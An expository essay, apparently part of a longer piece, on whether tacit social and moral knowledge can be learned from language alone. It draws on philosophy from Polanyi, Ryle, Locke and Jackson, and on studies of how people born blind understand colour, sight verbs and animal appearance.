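# How much social and moral knowledge can be learned from language without lived experience

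## What is tacit social knowledge, and why study people born blind?

Tacit social knowledge is what a person knows about how to behave around other people and uses without having put it into words, perhaps without being able to. For example, most adults lower their voices when a stranger steps into a lift, and they notice when somebody else keeps talking as loudly as they would on the street. Hardly anyone taught them this in words, and few could say how loud is too loud. That limit is a social norm, a shared expectation about how appropriate a behaviour is in a given situation. Language models, computer systems that learn by predicting text, have renewed interest in the old question of how much of this knowledge a learner could get from language alone, without lived experience (having perceived, felt or taken part in the thing in question).

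"Knowing how to talk in a lift" can mean at least four things. A learner may know stated facts, such as "people speak quietly in lifts", which she could hear from someone or read in an etiquette book. She may have picked up unstated regularities, such as that people lower their voices more around a stranger than around a colleague. She may have skill in applying what she knows, and so shout without hesitating when the doors are about to close on somebody's arm. She may also have acquaintance with what the experience is like, including the embarrassment of realising that everyone has been listening. A person can have some of these without the rest. For example, a diplomat who has just read the etiquette book has facts but not much skill, and a seven-year-old may behave perfectly well in lifts without being able to state any facts about them.

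### Knowing more than one can say

The term "tacit" comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, whose *Tacit Knowing* (1962) starts from the observation that there are things "we know but cannot tell". A cyclist can keep her balance without being able to say how, even if she holds an entirely wrong theory of it. Polanyi explains this in terms of attention. Someone who attends to a whole, such as a face, relies on particulars that she notices only as parts of that whole, and she tends to lose the whole if she turns her attention to them. People read moods from faces in this way and can name the signs only vaguely. Something similar happens in the lift, where a speaker often lowers her voice because she sees that a stranger is uncomfortable.

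He also cites an experiment in which people learned a pattern from exposure and used it, but could not report it. Psychologists briefly showed them nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects soon came to anticipate the shock when those syllables appeared, but when the experimenters questioned them, they picked out the wrong syllables.

Polanyi thought this limited what books can teach. He argued that a medical student can't use even a complete list of symptoms until she has practised at the bedside, because instructions always leave something for the pupil to work out herself. But his argument is about what an expert can put into instructions, and a learner may still pick up things from language that nobody set out to teach. People who could not state the rule about voices in lifts still write novels, complaints and anecdotes in which people follow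 or break it. Someone who reads enough of these might come to expect what the people in them expect, though whether and how far this happens is an empirical question.

The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle had made a related distinction some years earlier in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), between knowing that something is the case and knowing how to do something. He was arguing against what he called the "intellectualist legend", the view that acting intelligently always means first considering a rule and then carrying it out. He pointed to performances whose rules nobody has formulated. A wit cannot give recipes for jokes, and Ryle put tactful manners in the same class.

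Ryle's main objection is a regress. Considering a rule is itself something a person can do well or badly, so if every intelligent act had to follow an intelligent act of considering, that act would need another before it, and nobody could ever begin. The problem arises in choosing the relevant rule from the thousands a person holds, and again in fitting it to a case whose details no general rule can contain. Someone who has the rule "speak quietly in lifts" must still recognise when it applies, and that they may need to speak differently to a companion who is hard of hearing. Writing down the exceptions only produces more rules to choose from and fit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* makes the point about instructions in general, that following them is an achievement, open to error, which people master through practice. Ryle's opponents reply that a person's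 grasp of the rules may be implicit, and philosophers still disagree about whether knowing how is a form of knowing that. This section relies only on the observation that a person can have either the ability to recite a rule or the ability to apply it without having the other.

Ryle gives the example of a boy who learns chess without hearing or reading any of the rules. He watches other people's moves and notices which of his own they accept. Much social learning probably works this way. Someone who only read about chess games would miss the correction the boy gets when other people reject some of his moves.

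Ryle also argues that a single act doesn't show whether a person has the skill. A lout might do exactly what a tactful man did, and a drunkard might by chance make the one chess move that wrecks his opponent's plan. To find out whether a bull's eye was luck, we watch the marksman's other shots, in stronger wind and with the target moved. Likewise, one right answer about one lift is weak evidence of norm competence, the ability to recognise which norms apply in a situation, weigh them, and act accordingly. A useful test has to change the situation and check whether the judgement changes in the right way.

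### Moral rules and conventional ones

Speaking too loudly in a lift and pushing somebody out of one both break norms, but most people would hesitate to call them the same kind of wrong. The psychologist Elliot Turiel and his colleagues tested this distinction, mostly with children. They described a transgression and asked whether it would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it, or at a school with no rule against it. Children tended to answer that hitting would still be wrong because it hurts someone, but that calling the teacher by her first name would be fine if the school permitted it. On this view, moral rules concern harm, rights or fairness and apply everywhere, whatever any authority decides, while conventional rules hold because a group has adopted them.

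Later researchers found cases that are hard to classify. Jonathan Haidt and colleagues asked people in Brazil and the United States about acts that were offensive but harmed nobody, such as cleaning a bathroom with the national flag. Many respondents judged them wrong everywhere, as if they were moral violations. Conversely, in other work, adults judged some plainly harmful acts, such as flogging a sailor, more acceptable in a period when custom allowed them. So the features that were supposed to distinguish moral rules do not always occur together.

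The dispute matters for a learner who has only language. The only way to learn a convention is to find out what people there expect, and their talk is good evidence of that. If moral rules rest on harm, then having been hurt, or having watched someone else be hurt, seems to matter more for learning them than for learning conventions. How much more is hard to say while the boundary between the two remains in doubt.

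### Locke's blind man and Jackson's Mary

The best-known argument that words cannot replace experience comes from John Locke in the late seventeenth century. In *An Essay Concerning Humane Understanding, Volume 2*, Locke says that a definition shows the meaning of one word by using several others. He argues that these words can stand for the parts of a complex idea, but that a simple idea, such as a particular colour, has no parts and can only be conveyed by presenting the object to the right sense. Locke tells of a blind man who, after much reading and questioning of his friends, announced that he now understood scarlet and that it was like the sound of a trumpet. *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019) recounts another of Locke's examples, in which a blind person learns to call marigolds "yellow" but wrongly takes the word to refer to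 their texture.

Locke thought that complex ideas, unlike simple ones, can be learned from words, provided the learner already has the simple ideas that make them up from experience. A blind man can learn from words what a statue is, since touch has given him the idea of shape, but he cannot learn what a painting is. Locke thought moral words could be learned this way too. He held that people assemble ideas such as murder and adultery in their minds, and that they could have discussed sacrilege, and made laws against it, before anyone had committed it. A person can therefore know what adultery is without having encountered a case. But Locke also remarks that if every definition needed further definitions, the process would never end, so some ideas have to come from experience. A person who lacks one sense still gets simple ideas from the others, while a learner with no senses would get none.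 Locke's theory therefore gives reason to expect that blind people can understand moral words, and reason to doubt that a machine without senses can.

Locke grants the blind man one of the four kinds of knowledge, stated facts, since he can truly say that marigolds are yellow. Locke denies him acquaintance with yellow, and few would disagree. More contestably, Locke infers that without this acquaintance the man cannot understand the word. This inference ignores unstated regularities, such as which colours resemble each other or which things vary in colour, and a person might learn those without ever seeing a colour. The National Eye Institute's *Johns Hopkins upends adage that blind people lack deep knowledge* (2021) reports that people born blind understand that two bananas are likely to match in colour, and why.

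Three centuries after Locke, the philosopher Frank Jackson gave the argument a purer form in *Epiphenomenal Qualia* (1982). He imagined Mary, a brilliant scientist who has to investigate the world from a black-and-white room through a black-and-white television. She acquires all the physical information about what happens when people see ripe tomatoes and call them red. Jackson found it obvious that she would learn something when she left the room. If so, she had all the physical information but still lacked some knowledge, and physicalism, the thesis that all correct information is physical, is false. Locke had imagined a similar case in an earlier part of his *Essay concerning Humane Understanding*, where a child who sees only black and white until adulthood has no more idea of scarlet than someone who has never eaten an oyster has of its taste.

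Jackson's story of Mary is a poor argument about the limits of language, because he was arguing against a theory of what the world contains. In his 1986 restatement, which the University at Buffalo's *Jackson quotes* (2009) reproduces, Mary learns from black-and-white books and televised lectures and comes to know every physical fact, including the causal ones. She could presumably say which objects are red, which reds people confuse, and how drivers react to a red light. The story therefore assumes that she can learn facts and regularities without experiencing colour, and that she lacks only acquaintance with it.

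Jackson thought the point extended beyond colour. His list of things that physical information leaves out includes pains, itches and "pangs of jealousy", and somebody who had never felt jealousy or shame would be in the same position with those feelings as Mary is with red. But he later gave up the argument. *Postscript on Qualia* holds that the redness of red could in principle be deduced from enough physical information about our world. By 2003 he thought that Mary, on release, enters a new kind of state, and that knowing what it is like to be in that state is presumably being able to recognise, remember and imagine it. If that is right, acquaintance is closer to a skill than to an extra fact. The question for social knowledge is then whether judging the lift correctly ever requires the ability to imagine the embarrassment.

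### What follows when one channel is missing

A language model seems to offer a direct test. Developers feed it a stretch of text, and it assigns a probability to every word that might come next (strictly, to every "token", which may be a fragment of a word). The training program then computes a penalty, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that does come next. The penalty is about 0.7 for a word given even odds and 4.6 for a word given one chance in a hundred. The program adjusts the model's internal numbers, which may run to billions, so that the penalty would have been a little smaller, and repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. Nobody enters a rule about lifts, but after "a stranger stepped in, and she lowered her", a model that favours "voice" incurs a smaller penalty than one that favours "umbrella", so training rewards some trace of the norm. This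 is called distributional learning, or learning what words mean from the other words they occur with. Trott's *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 2)* gives the linguist J. R. Firth's motto for it: one knows a word "by the company it keeps". Most current models also train on images and on people's ratings of their answers, so the clearest case is a text-only model, whose training data contained no images, sound or other sensory recordings.

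A text-only model lacks every sense, a body, a childhood and in-person social experience, so it is hard to tell which of these explains a failure. People born blind, meaning people with at most minimal light perception since birth, lack sight but have the rest. Kim and colleagues point out that a sighted person may learn that elephants are grey by visiting a zoo, hearing people talk or reading. Comparing people with different sensory histories is one way to separate the effects of these redundant sources. If people born blind know something as well as sighted people do, sight is not necessary for knowing it.

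That inference is sound but narrow. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* (Ostarek and Bottini, 2021) discusses whether thinking about a thing relies on the brain's systems for perceiving and acting. It sets out three possibilities: those systems might be strictly necessary for understanding, they might contribute to it without being necessary, or they might contribute nothing. Good performance by someone who lacks a channel, such as sight, excludes only the claim that that channel is strictly necessary, so sighted people may still be using sight to understand.

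Another sense may also have made up for the missing experience. People born without hands understand and remember hand actions much as others do, but they have watched hands all their lives. A blind person's understanding of "glimmer" or "stare" could likewise draw on touch, hearing or the feeling of effort. Ostarek and Bottini single out colour because only sight gives direct experience of it. Whatever a person born blind knows about colour has to come from what other people say and what she works out for herself.

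Social norms are more like hand actions than colour in this respect. Someone who has never been in a lift has still stood in queues and sat on crowded buses, and could apply much of what they learned there. Colour makes for a cleaner experiment, but it is further from social knowledge, which is what we want to understand.

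## What do people born blind know about colour and sight, and what do they miss?

Blind children begin to say "look" and "see" at about two and a half, often as early as sighted children do. Educational psychologists in the 1930s thought that blind people who used such words were parroting. Bedny, Koster-Hale and colleagues write in *There's more to "sparkle" than meets the eye* that these psychologists called the words "verbalisms" because they thought the words were meaningless. The psychologists Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman tested this idea with a blind three-year-old, apparently the girl later papers call Kelli.

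In *The Meaning of Vision-Related Terms to a Blind Child*, Landau and Gleitman describe giving simple commands to a blind girl and to four blindfolded sighted children of her age. When told to touch a table, all five children tapped or banged it. When told to look at it, the sighted children turned their covered eyes towards it. They did this even when told to look with their hands, and did nothing sensible with their hands (some pressed their palms together as if praying). The blind girl kept her head still and ran her hands all over the table. When told "touch the table but don't look at it", she banged it, and when then told she could look, she explored every surface. Landau and Gleitman concluded that "look" meant the same to all five children, roughly "explore with the sense you mainly use to find out about objects". Other blind children, when told to look up, reached up and felt the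 space above them, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Learning Language Outside the Box*.

The girl also knew that looking works differently for sighted people. When asked to let her mother touch something, she put it in her mother's hand, but when asked to let her mother see it, she usually held it up at a distance. She turned round to show the back of her trousers, whichever way she had been facing. To stop her mother seeing an object, she put her body in between. Bedny and colleagues add that Kelli, at four, hid an object in her pocket for the same purpose, and that she understood that sighted people could perceive colours and she could not. This is already modest social knowledge, because it concerns what another person can perceive from where she stands, and the girl could act on it.

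To find out how Kelli had learned this, Landau and Gleitman went through fifteen hours of video of her with her mother, recorded before she used "look" and "see" freely. As they had guessed, her mother said these verbs when Kelli had something in her hands or within reach, but she said nearly every other verb at such moments too, so the situation alone could not separate "look" from "play" or "put". Grammar helped more, because the mother said things like "Let's see if Granny's home", and nobody says "Let's put if Granny's home". People also say "give a book to Mary" but not "see a book to Mary". Which sentences a verb fits into depends partly on what it means, so a child who notices the pattern has a clue that seeing is a way of finding things out. Grammar and situation together were enough to tell apart all the common verbs in the recordings. Kelli therefore did not learn from language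 alone, since she held objects while her mother talked and her mother responded to what she did.

### Which colours are alike

Knowing how colours relate to each other takes much more than knowing that objects have colours. In 1978 Gloria Marmor, a researcher at Princeton, gave participants 36 cards, each with a pair of colour words such as green and gold, and asked them to rank the pairs by similarity, according to The American Scholar's *Describing a Visual World Without Vision*. Shepard and Cooper (1992) and Saysani and colleagues (2018) later studied the same question. On average, blind people's answers form much the same colour wheel as sighted people's, in which red is like orange, orange is like yellow, and so on to violet, which is like both blue and red. The link between violet and red is impressive because they are at opposite ends of the rainbow, so someone who had only memorised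 the order of its colours would place them furthest apart.

Blind adults differ from one another more than the averages show. Bedny and colleagues note that some reproduce the colour wheel while others give idiosyncratic answers far from it, and that sighted adults vary less. They conclude that a person can acquire typical knowledge of colour similarity without sight, but that sight is a particularly efficient way to acquire it. This seems right, because anyone with normal colour vision will learn that orange is close to red, even without any interest in colour. A blind person must have heard the relevant remarks, and probably cared enough to remember them.

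Looser associations with colour show a similar pattern. Blind people, like sighted people, link blue with cold and red with hot. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues found in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (2018) that people blind from early in life also judge red to be heavier than yellow, but less strongly than sighted people do. It's a little surprising that they make this association at all, because people probably rarely talk about how heavy red is.

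### Peeking, staring and sparkling

Blind people do better with verbs of looking and shining than with colours. Bedny and colleagues asked 25 people born blind and 22 sighted people to each rate 2,041 pairs of verbs for similarity in meaning, on a scale from 1 to 7. The verbs included 14 for looking ("peek", "stare", "glance") and 15 for giving off light ("sparkle", "glow", "blaze"), along with verbs of touching, sound, movement and finding out.

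Even two groups of sighted people never agree perfectly, so the researchers collected ratings from a further 266 sighted people online and asked whether the blind group agreed with this reference group any less than the first sighted group did. They measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 when two groups put the pairs of verbs in the same order of similarity and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The correlation with the reference group was 0.84 for sighted participants and 0.81 for blind participants on verbs of looking, and 0.91 and 0.93 on verbs of light. Individuals agreed with the reference group less closely than the group averages did, at roughly 0.5 for looking and 0.6 for light, whether they were blind or sighted. Blind participants disagreed among themselves no more than sighted participants did, although they do disagree more about colours.

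Both groups also distinguished prolonged, intense looking (leering, gawking, staring) from brief looking (peeking, glancing, glimpsing), and both of these from plain seeing and viewing. They ordered the verbs of light by brightness ("blaze" and "flash" are brighter than "glow" and "twinkle") and by steadiness ("blaze" and "glow" are steadier than "flash" and "twinkle"). Blind participants kept "look" well apart from "touch", although Kelli had looked with her hands. Bedny and colleagues suggest that when nobody says who is looking, even blind speakers assume the person can see.

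Bedny and colleagues think it unlikely that the blind participants knew only which words tend to occur together, not what they mean. They point out that similarity ratings predict how people do on other tasks, such as deciding whether a robin is a bird, and that blind people use and define these verbs sensibly. A blind woman whom Landau and Gleitman interviewed explained "notice" by saying that you could sit in a rocking chair and not notice its colour. I find the definitions more convincing evidence than the similarity ratings.

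The evidence linking similarity ratings to other tasks presumably comes mostly from studies of sighted people, so we can learn little from it about how blind people arrive at their ratings.

People born blind probably understand sight verbs better than colours because many of the differences between the verbs are not purely visual. A stare lasts longer than a glance, just as a long feel lasts longer than a quick pat. Sounds and lights can both be strong or weak, steady or intermittent. *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals* (Dutriaux and Bottini, 2025) calls such concepts "remappable", meaning that another sense can supply what sight usually does. To look for signs of this, the researchers had people memorise phrases such as "to see a guitar" with their hands either on the table or behind their backs. Posture affected memory for the seeing phrases only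 in blind participants, which suggests that they connect seeing with the hands. But the result is difficult to interpret because putting the hands behind the back made these phrases easier to remember, and the researchers had expected it to make them harder.

### Bananas, stop signs and polar bears

A 2021 study by Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University examined colour, which cannot be remapped. The study is the most direct test so far of Locke's claim that a blind man can learn that marigolds are yellow without understanding what he has learned. *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (Barratt, 2021) describes three experiments with 20 people born blind and 19 sighted people.

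The researchers first asked participants for a common colour of each of 54 things. These included natural things, such as strawberries, artefacts whose colour serves a purpose, such as stop signs, and artefacts whose colour doesn't, such as books and cars. Only half of the blind participants said that bananas were yellow, while nearly all the sighted ones did. Blind participants were also less likely to call stop signs red. Blindness made the most difference in this part of the study, and Locke thought a blind man could pick up this sort of fact.

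The researchers then asked how likely it was that two things of the same kind, picked at random, would have the same colour. Blind and sighted participants both thought that two bananas or two stop signs probably would, and that two cars were less likely to. So a participant who was wrong about the colour of bananas could still know that two bananas would probably be the same colour. Blind participants did, though, distinguish somewhat less sharply between natural things and things like cars.

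People might have answered these questions from memory, having heard about red cars and blue cars, so the second experiment used invented things. Participants imagined exploring a remote island with its own plants, tools and customs, and finding, for example, a spiky green gem the size of a hand or a triangular yellow gadget the size of a thumb. They then judged how likely the next one was to be the same colour. Blind and sighted people gave much the same answers, and again they expected natural things, and artefacts whose colour had a function, to match more often than other artefacts. Like the test Ryle wanted for his marksman, in which the target is moved, this experiment tested people on new cases. The participants had to work from an intuitive theory, an everyday causal explanation of why things are as they are, which supports predictions about such cases. The theory could have been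 simple, because someone could do well with little more than the ideas that natural things of one kind tend to look alike, that signals have to be recognisable, and that people choose the colour of most other things to suit themselves.

In the third experiment, researchers directly asked participants to explain why things have the colours they do, such as why carrots are orange. For natural things, around a third of the answers in both groups amounted to "it just is that way", and a similar share described a process, such as photosynthesis making plants green. For artefacts whose colour has a function, about half of each group mentioned convention and a quarter mentioned visibility. For other artefacts, the most common explanation in both groups was taste, but 64% of one group gave it, compared with 44% of the other.

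Polar bears produced the most memorable answers. All the sighted participants said that polar bears are white, to blend in with the snow. Quite a few of the blind participants said that they are black, to absorb heat and stay warm, according to Neuroscience News' *Blind People Can't See Color but Understand It the Same Way*. Kim's comment was that the explanation is coherent even though the colour is wrong. That seems fair, and it also shows how little a good theory settles. An animal in the Arctic has reason to hide and reason to keep warm, and these point to opposite colours. To know which one won, you have to look at a bear or hear from someone who has. (Polar bears do have black skin under their fur, and people like to repeat this, so some participants may have been half-remembering a fact rather than reasoning.)

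Bedny's conclusion nearly reverses Locke's. She argues that talk conveys an understanding of colour better than it conveys arbitrary facts about colour. The results support her claim for the fairly broad understanding the experiments tested, but it doesn't hold for every arbitrary fact, because some come up often in conversation. Hauptman, Keil and colleagues point out in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* that most blind people agree that school buses are yellow.

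Hauptman and colleagues also found an intermediate case when they asked people to guess how many colours various objects have, such as a fairy tale book and an instruction manual. Blind participants gave the fairy tale book more colours, as sighted participants did. One blind participant explained that colours grab a child's attention, while a sighted participant said that the ones at home were colourful. But the blind participants' estimates correlated less well with those of a sighted reference group (0.59 on average, against 0.72 for other sighted people). People can make fairly good estimates from knowing what an object is for, and having seen such objects improves their estimates a little.

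If social knowledge is similar to knowledge of colour, a learner who relied on talk might understand why people greet each other and why guests bring presents, but be unsure how many kisses to give or how much to spend. Those details are often arbitrary, and people who can see what everyone else is doing have little reason to mention them.

### Knowing a colour without using it

The tasks so far have all asked about sight or colour, or used words for them. The best evidence on how blind people behave when nobody mentions colour comes from Connolly, Gleitman and Thompson-Schill (2007). Mamus, Speed and colleagues (2025) summarise the study in *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*. Blind participants knew facts such as that apples are red, but unlike sighted participants they did not use colour when judging how similar fruits and vegetables were. Speed, Poort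 and colleagues (2025) add in *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* that all but a small subset of the blind participants named the colours accurately.

This finding matters more for tacit knowledge than any of the successes above. The sighted participants used colour in their judgements unprompted, while the blind participants could state the colour but didn't use it. The social equivalent would be a newcomer who can say, when asked, that people here don't discuss money at dinner, but still asks the host at dinner what the house cost.

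Blind people may sensibly leave colour out because it matters little to them, rather than because they fail to use what they know. A blind cook, for example, has little use for the colour of a tomato and learns more from its smell, firmness and taste. The experiment can't separate these two explanations, but on either one, an observer who tested only whether people knew the colours would have overestimated how alike the two groups were.

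Speed and colleagues asked 17 Dutch speakers who had been blind since birth or early childhood, and 17 sighted ones, to rate from 0 to 5 how strongly people experience various things through each sense. The 100 words they rated named animals, musical instruments, food, things with a distinctive feel and things with a distinctive smell. Blind participants gave sight an average rating of 4.09 and sighted participants 4.36, a difference that was not statistically significant. Blind participants rated touch higher than sighted participants did, at 3.35 against 2.74. This held for every category except animals, few of which people usually touch (the list included alligators and storks).

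The averages again hide disagreement about particular things. Across the 100 words, the two groups' ratings correlated at 0.93 for touch and 0.94 for smell, but only at 0.55 for sight. Blind participants rated kerosene as more visual than sighted participants did, and perfume as much less visual, perhaps because they had no experience of the bottles. The researchers asked what "people" experience, because they assumed that blind participants would otherwise answer 0 for sight every time. The ratings therefore show what blind people know about how a mostly sighted population perceives things, and are weaker evidence about how blind people themselves think of a cello or a lemon. In a study that instead asked what "you" experience, deaf participants rated words as less strongly connected with hearing than hearing participants did.

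To avoid relying on verbal answers, Mamus and colleagues asked 30 Turkish speakers who had been blind from birth or early in life, and 30 sighted ones, to convey words such as "spoon", "bridge" and "dog" in six seconds of silent gesture, for someone else to guess later. Blind participants produced gestures for about as many handheld objects as sighted participants, but for fewer large objects and animals. They also traced outlines in the air much less often and were less likely to act out an animal's movements. For "spoon", sighted people tended to mime eating, while blind people showed the hollow shape of the bowl.

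Blind participants were less likely than sighted participants to produce any gesture at all, but the difference was clear only for things that are hard to explore by hand. A general tendency among blind people to gesture less, because they have never watched anyone else do it, wouldn't explain this pattern. It may still be part of the explanation, since sighted participants often added a second or third gesture even for handheld objects.

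The same participants then wrote down features of each thing. The two groups' lists overlapped a great deal and contained about the same total number of perceptual features. Blind participants listed fewer colours and sizes for animals and more of the sounds animals make. A sighted person might write that a lion is yellow, but blind participants at most called something "colourful". Blind participants also mentioned the shapes of large objects more often than sighted participants did, but drew those shapes less often. Mamus and colleagues suggest that knowing the category a shape belongs to, which language can convey, may differ from knowing its contours. Someone can know that a bridge is arched without a clear idea of how the arch curves. Similarly, someone could know that people speak "quietly" in a lift without a clear idea of how quietly.

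### Early words

Missing a sense also affects which words children say early on. In *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers*, Campbell, Davis and colleagues (2025) used checklists on which parents mark the words their child says. They compared 36 children born blind with 72 sighted children who had vocabularies of the same size. The matching matters because most young blind children say somewhat fewer words than sighted children their age. Blind children were less likely to say highly visual words, such as "blue" and "see". Deaf children who signed were also less likely than hearing children to produce words about sound, such as the sign for "hear". Even so, before they turned two, some children produced words for things they could not perceive.

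This fits less well with Landau and Gleitman's report that blind children often say "look" and "see" as early as sighted children do. But they followed only three children, and a difference in likelihood across a large group is easy to miss in so small a sample. The checklists record what children say, and a child may understand a word well before she has any reason to say it. Most likely, missing a sense delays learning the related words but doesn't prevent it. Bedny and colleagues found no difference between blind and sighted adults, at least for verbs such as "peek" and "sparkle".

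### What brain imaging adds

Blind and sighted people may reach the same answers in different ways, and brain imaging offers some evidence that they do. Dutriaux and Bottini describe two studies of how the brain represents similarity between colours. In sighted people, the researchers found these similarities represented in a region of the visual cortex that processes colour, but in blind people they found them only in regions associated with abstract knowledge. Other studies found that blind and sighted people use largely the same regions for properties that can also be learned by touch, such as shape.

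However, blind people do not seem to treat visual things as wholly abstract. Campbell and colleagues cite a study by Striem-Amit and colleagues in which blind adults' brains responded differently to "rainbow", which blind people cannot perceive, than to "freedom", which nobody can perceive. The response to "rainbow" also differed from the response to "rain", which blind people can feel and hear.

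All of this evidence is correlational, and scans of blind people's visual cortex need particular care. Ostarek and Bottini point out that in people born blind, the occipital lobe, at the back of the brain, also responds to language. Activity there therefore doesn't prove that a blind person is doing anything like seeing. The colour results are easier to interpret because they differ between blind and sighted people. They are at least consistent with Connolly's finding that blind people can know a colour without drawing on it as sighted people do.

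The table sorts these findings by how much people blind from birth or early life share sighted people's knowledge. The last row is included for completeness, since no experiment of this kind could show that a blind person knows what red looks like.

| How far shared | What the knowledge is about | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | How seeing works for other people | A blind three-year-old held things up for her mother to see and blocked her view on request (Landau and Gleitman) |
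| Shared | Meanings of verbs such as "peek" and "sparkle" | Blind adults agreed with a sighted reference group as well as other sighted adults did (Bedny and colleagues) |
| Largely shared | Which kinds of thing have a consistent colour, and why | Similar judgements about real and imaginary objects, and similar explanations (Barratt) |
| Partly shared | Which colours are alike | The average answers form a colour wheel, but some individuals depart from it a long way (Bedny and colleagues) |
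| Partly shared | Colours of particular things | Half of the blind participants called bananas yellow (Barratt) |
| Partly shared | How visual particular things are | Similar averages, but a correlation of only 0.55 across words (Speed and colleagues) |
| Mostly missed | Contours of large objects and movements of animals | Fewer outlines traced and fewer animals acted out in silent gesture (Mamus and colleagues) |
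| Missed | Using colour unprompted | Blind participants who knew the colours of fruit did not use them in judging similarity (Connolly and colleagues, as Mamus and colleagues report) |
| Missed | What colours look like | Not testable with these methods |

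## How do people born blind learn what things look like?

A person born blind who knows that flamingos have feathers has probably never touched a flamingo. Either someone told her, or she worked it out from knowing that flamingos are birds. The difference matters for anything else people might learn from language, including norms, because someone who only remembers what she has heard can't deal with a case nobody has mentioned, while someone who works things out can, though she will sometimes be wrong.

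Kim and colleagues designed their 2019 study of animal appearance to distinguish between two hypotheses, learning from description and inference from kind. If blind people learn from description, they mostly remember statements such as "elephants are grey". They should then disagree with sighted people most about the features that are hardest to put into words, such as a swan's outline rather than its colour. If they infer from kind, they work out an animal's appearance from the category it belongs to. For example, they learn through language that a robin is a bird and that birds have feathers and wings, and conclude that a robin has them too. They should then agree with sighted people about features that follow from the kind of animal, even when those features are hard to describe.

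People could do both, and the researchers wanted to know which people rely on more. Inference from kind was a reasonable candidate because sighted children do something similar. They expect two animals that look different to have more similar insides than an animal and an artefact that looks like it, even before they know what the insides are.

### Sorting thirty animals

The study compared 20 people born blind, whom the researchers met at a convention of the National Federation of the Blind, with 20 sighted people of similar age and education. Another 35 sighted people did some of the tasks online, and the researchers used their answers as a basis for comparison. In the main task, each participant received 30 cards with animal names in print or braille and sorted them into as many piles as they liked, first by body shape, then by skin texture, then by colour.

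To compare how participants had sorted the 30 animals, the researchers gave each of the 435 possible pairs a 1 if a participant had put both animals in the same pile and a 0 if not. They averaged these scores within each group, so the average for crow and bat is the share of the group that put them in the same pile. They then correlated the blind group's averages with the sighted group's.

They also needed a measure of how easily each feature goes into words. For this they used the labels that sighted participants gave their piles, and a formula called Simpson's Diversity Index:

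*D* = Σ *n*(*n* − 1) / *N*(*N* − 1)

Here *n* is the number of times participants used a particular word for an animal, *N* is the total number of words they used for it, and the sum runs over the different words. *D* is the chance that two of the *N* words drawn at random are the same. If 15 people call the polar bear's pile "white" and 5 call it "cream", *D* is (15 × 14 + 5 × 4) / (20 × 19), or about 0.61. If everyone uses a different word, *D* is 0.

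| | Shape | Texture | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the blind and sighted groups | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.35 |
| Average correlation of one sighted person with the other sighted people | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Average correlation of one blind person with the sighted group | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| How easily sighted people put it into words (*D*) | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| Correlation of sighted people's piles with evolutionary relatedness | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.03 |
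| Correlation of blind people's piles with evolutionary relatedness | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.21 |

Blind and sighted participants agreed least about the animals' colour, although colour was by far the easiest feature to put into words. Sighted participants grouped polar bears, sheep and swans as white, and pigs and flamingos as pink, but the blind group's colour piles showed no such groupings. The two groups agreed most about shape, which was the hardest feature to describe. Participants' labels for shape were long, varied from person to person, and often fitted several piles ("four legs", "large"). If blind people learned what animals look like from descriptions, the groups should have agreed most about the features that are easiest to describe.

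Kim and colleagues explain this by saying that an animal's kind is a good guide to its shape and texture but usually not to its colour. Polar bears, sheep and swans, for example, are all white but aren't closely related. The last two rows of the table fit this explanation. Sighted people's colour piles didn't reflect which animals are related, but blind people's did slightly, perhaps because some of them relied on kind when they had no better information.

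Someone who knows only that a flamingo is a bird can infer that it has feathers, wings and two legs, but not that it is pink, even though the colour has a cause in the flamingo's diet. Bats are more complicated because they resemble different animals in different ways. Blind participants treated bats as like other mammals in texture and like birds in shape. Someone who reasoned only from "mammal" would have given the bat four legs and put it with the deer. To infer both answers, a person has to see that fur goes with being a mammal and that a winged outline goes with flying, so they need some grasp of which properties depend on which facts.

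The bat is weak evidence for inference, though, because the answers are correct and a blind person might simply have heard that bats are furry and have wings. Mistakes are more revealing. When the researchers asked whether various animals had skin, fur, scales or feathers, half the blind participants said that hippos have fur, 45% said so of rhinos and 30% of elephants. Almost all the sighted participants said skin. It's hard to believe that anyone had told the blind participants about furry hippos, but fur is a good guess for a land mammal. More than half of them also gave sharks scales, as one would expect of a fish, while most sighted participants chose skin. (Sharks do have scales, but too fine to see easily.)

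In another task, participants heard the names of three animals and picked the one whose shape was most different. They were told to ignore what type of animal each was. For parrot, ostrich and giraffe, 65% of sighted participants picked the parrot, presumably because the other two have long necks and long legs. Among blind participants, 63% picked the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird.

Inferring an animal's appearance from its kind also seems to fail for finer distinctions. Most blind participants knew that elephants are bigger than rhinos, but only sighted participants consistently ranked bears above cows in size, or giraffes above elephants in height.

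The argument against learning from description calls for some caution because it compares three features that differ in more than how easily people describe them. Locke thought a blind man could learn about shapes from words because he knows shape by touch. This would also explain why the groups agreed least on colour, and Kim and colleagues concede that they cannot fully exclude it. They reply that blind people do learn a good deal about colour, but that shows only that they can learn about it, and it could still be harder.

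The groups also disagreed about what animals eat, rather more than about shape, even though diet isn't part of an animal's appearance. Blind participants rated the animals as less familiar, too. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from blind participants knowing less about animals, perhaps because sighted people learn a lot from wildlife films.

The most important weakness is the assumption that because people can easily describe a colour when a researcher asks, they also do so in conversation. Kim and colleagues mention that people might talk less about animals' colours than about their shapes, but say they know of no evidence for this. Two groups of critics soon wrote to the journal, and the second provided some evidence for it.

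### What word vectors recover

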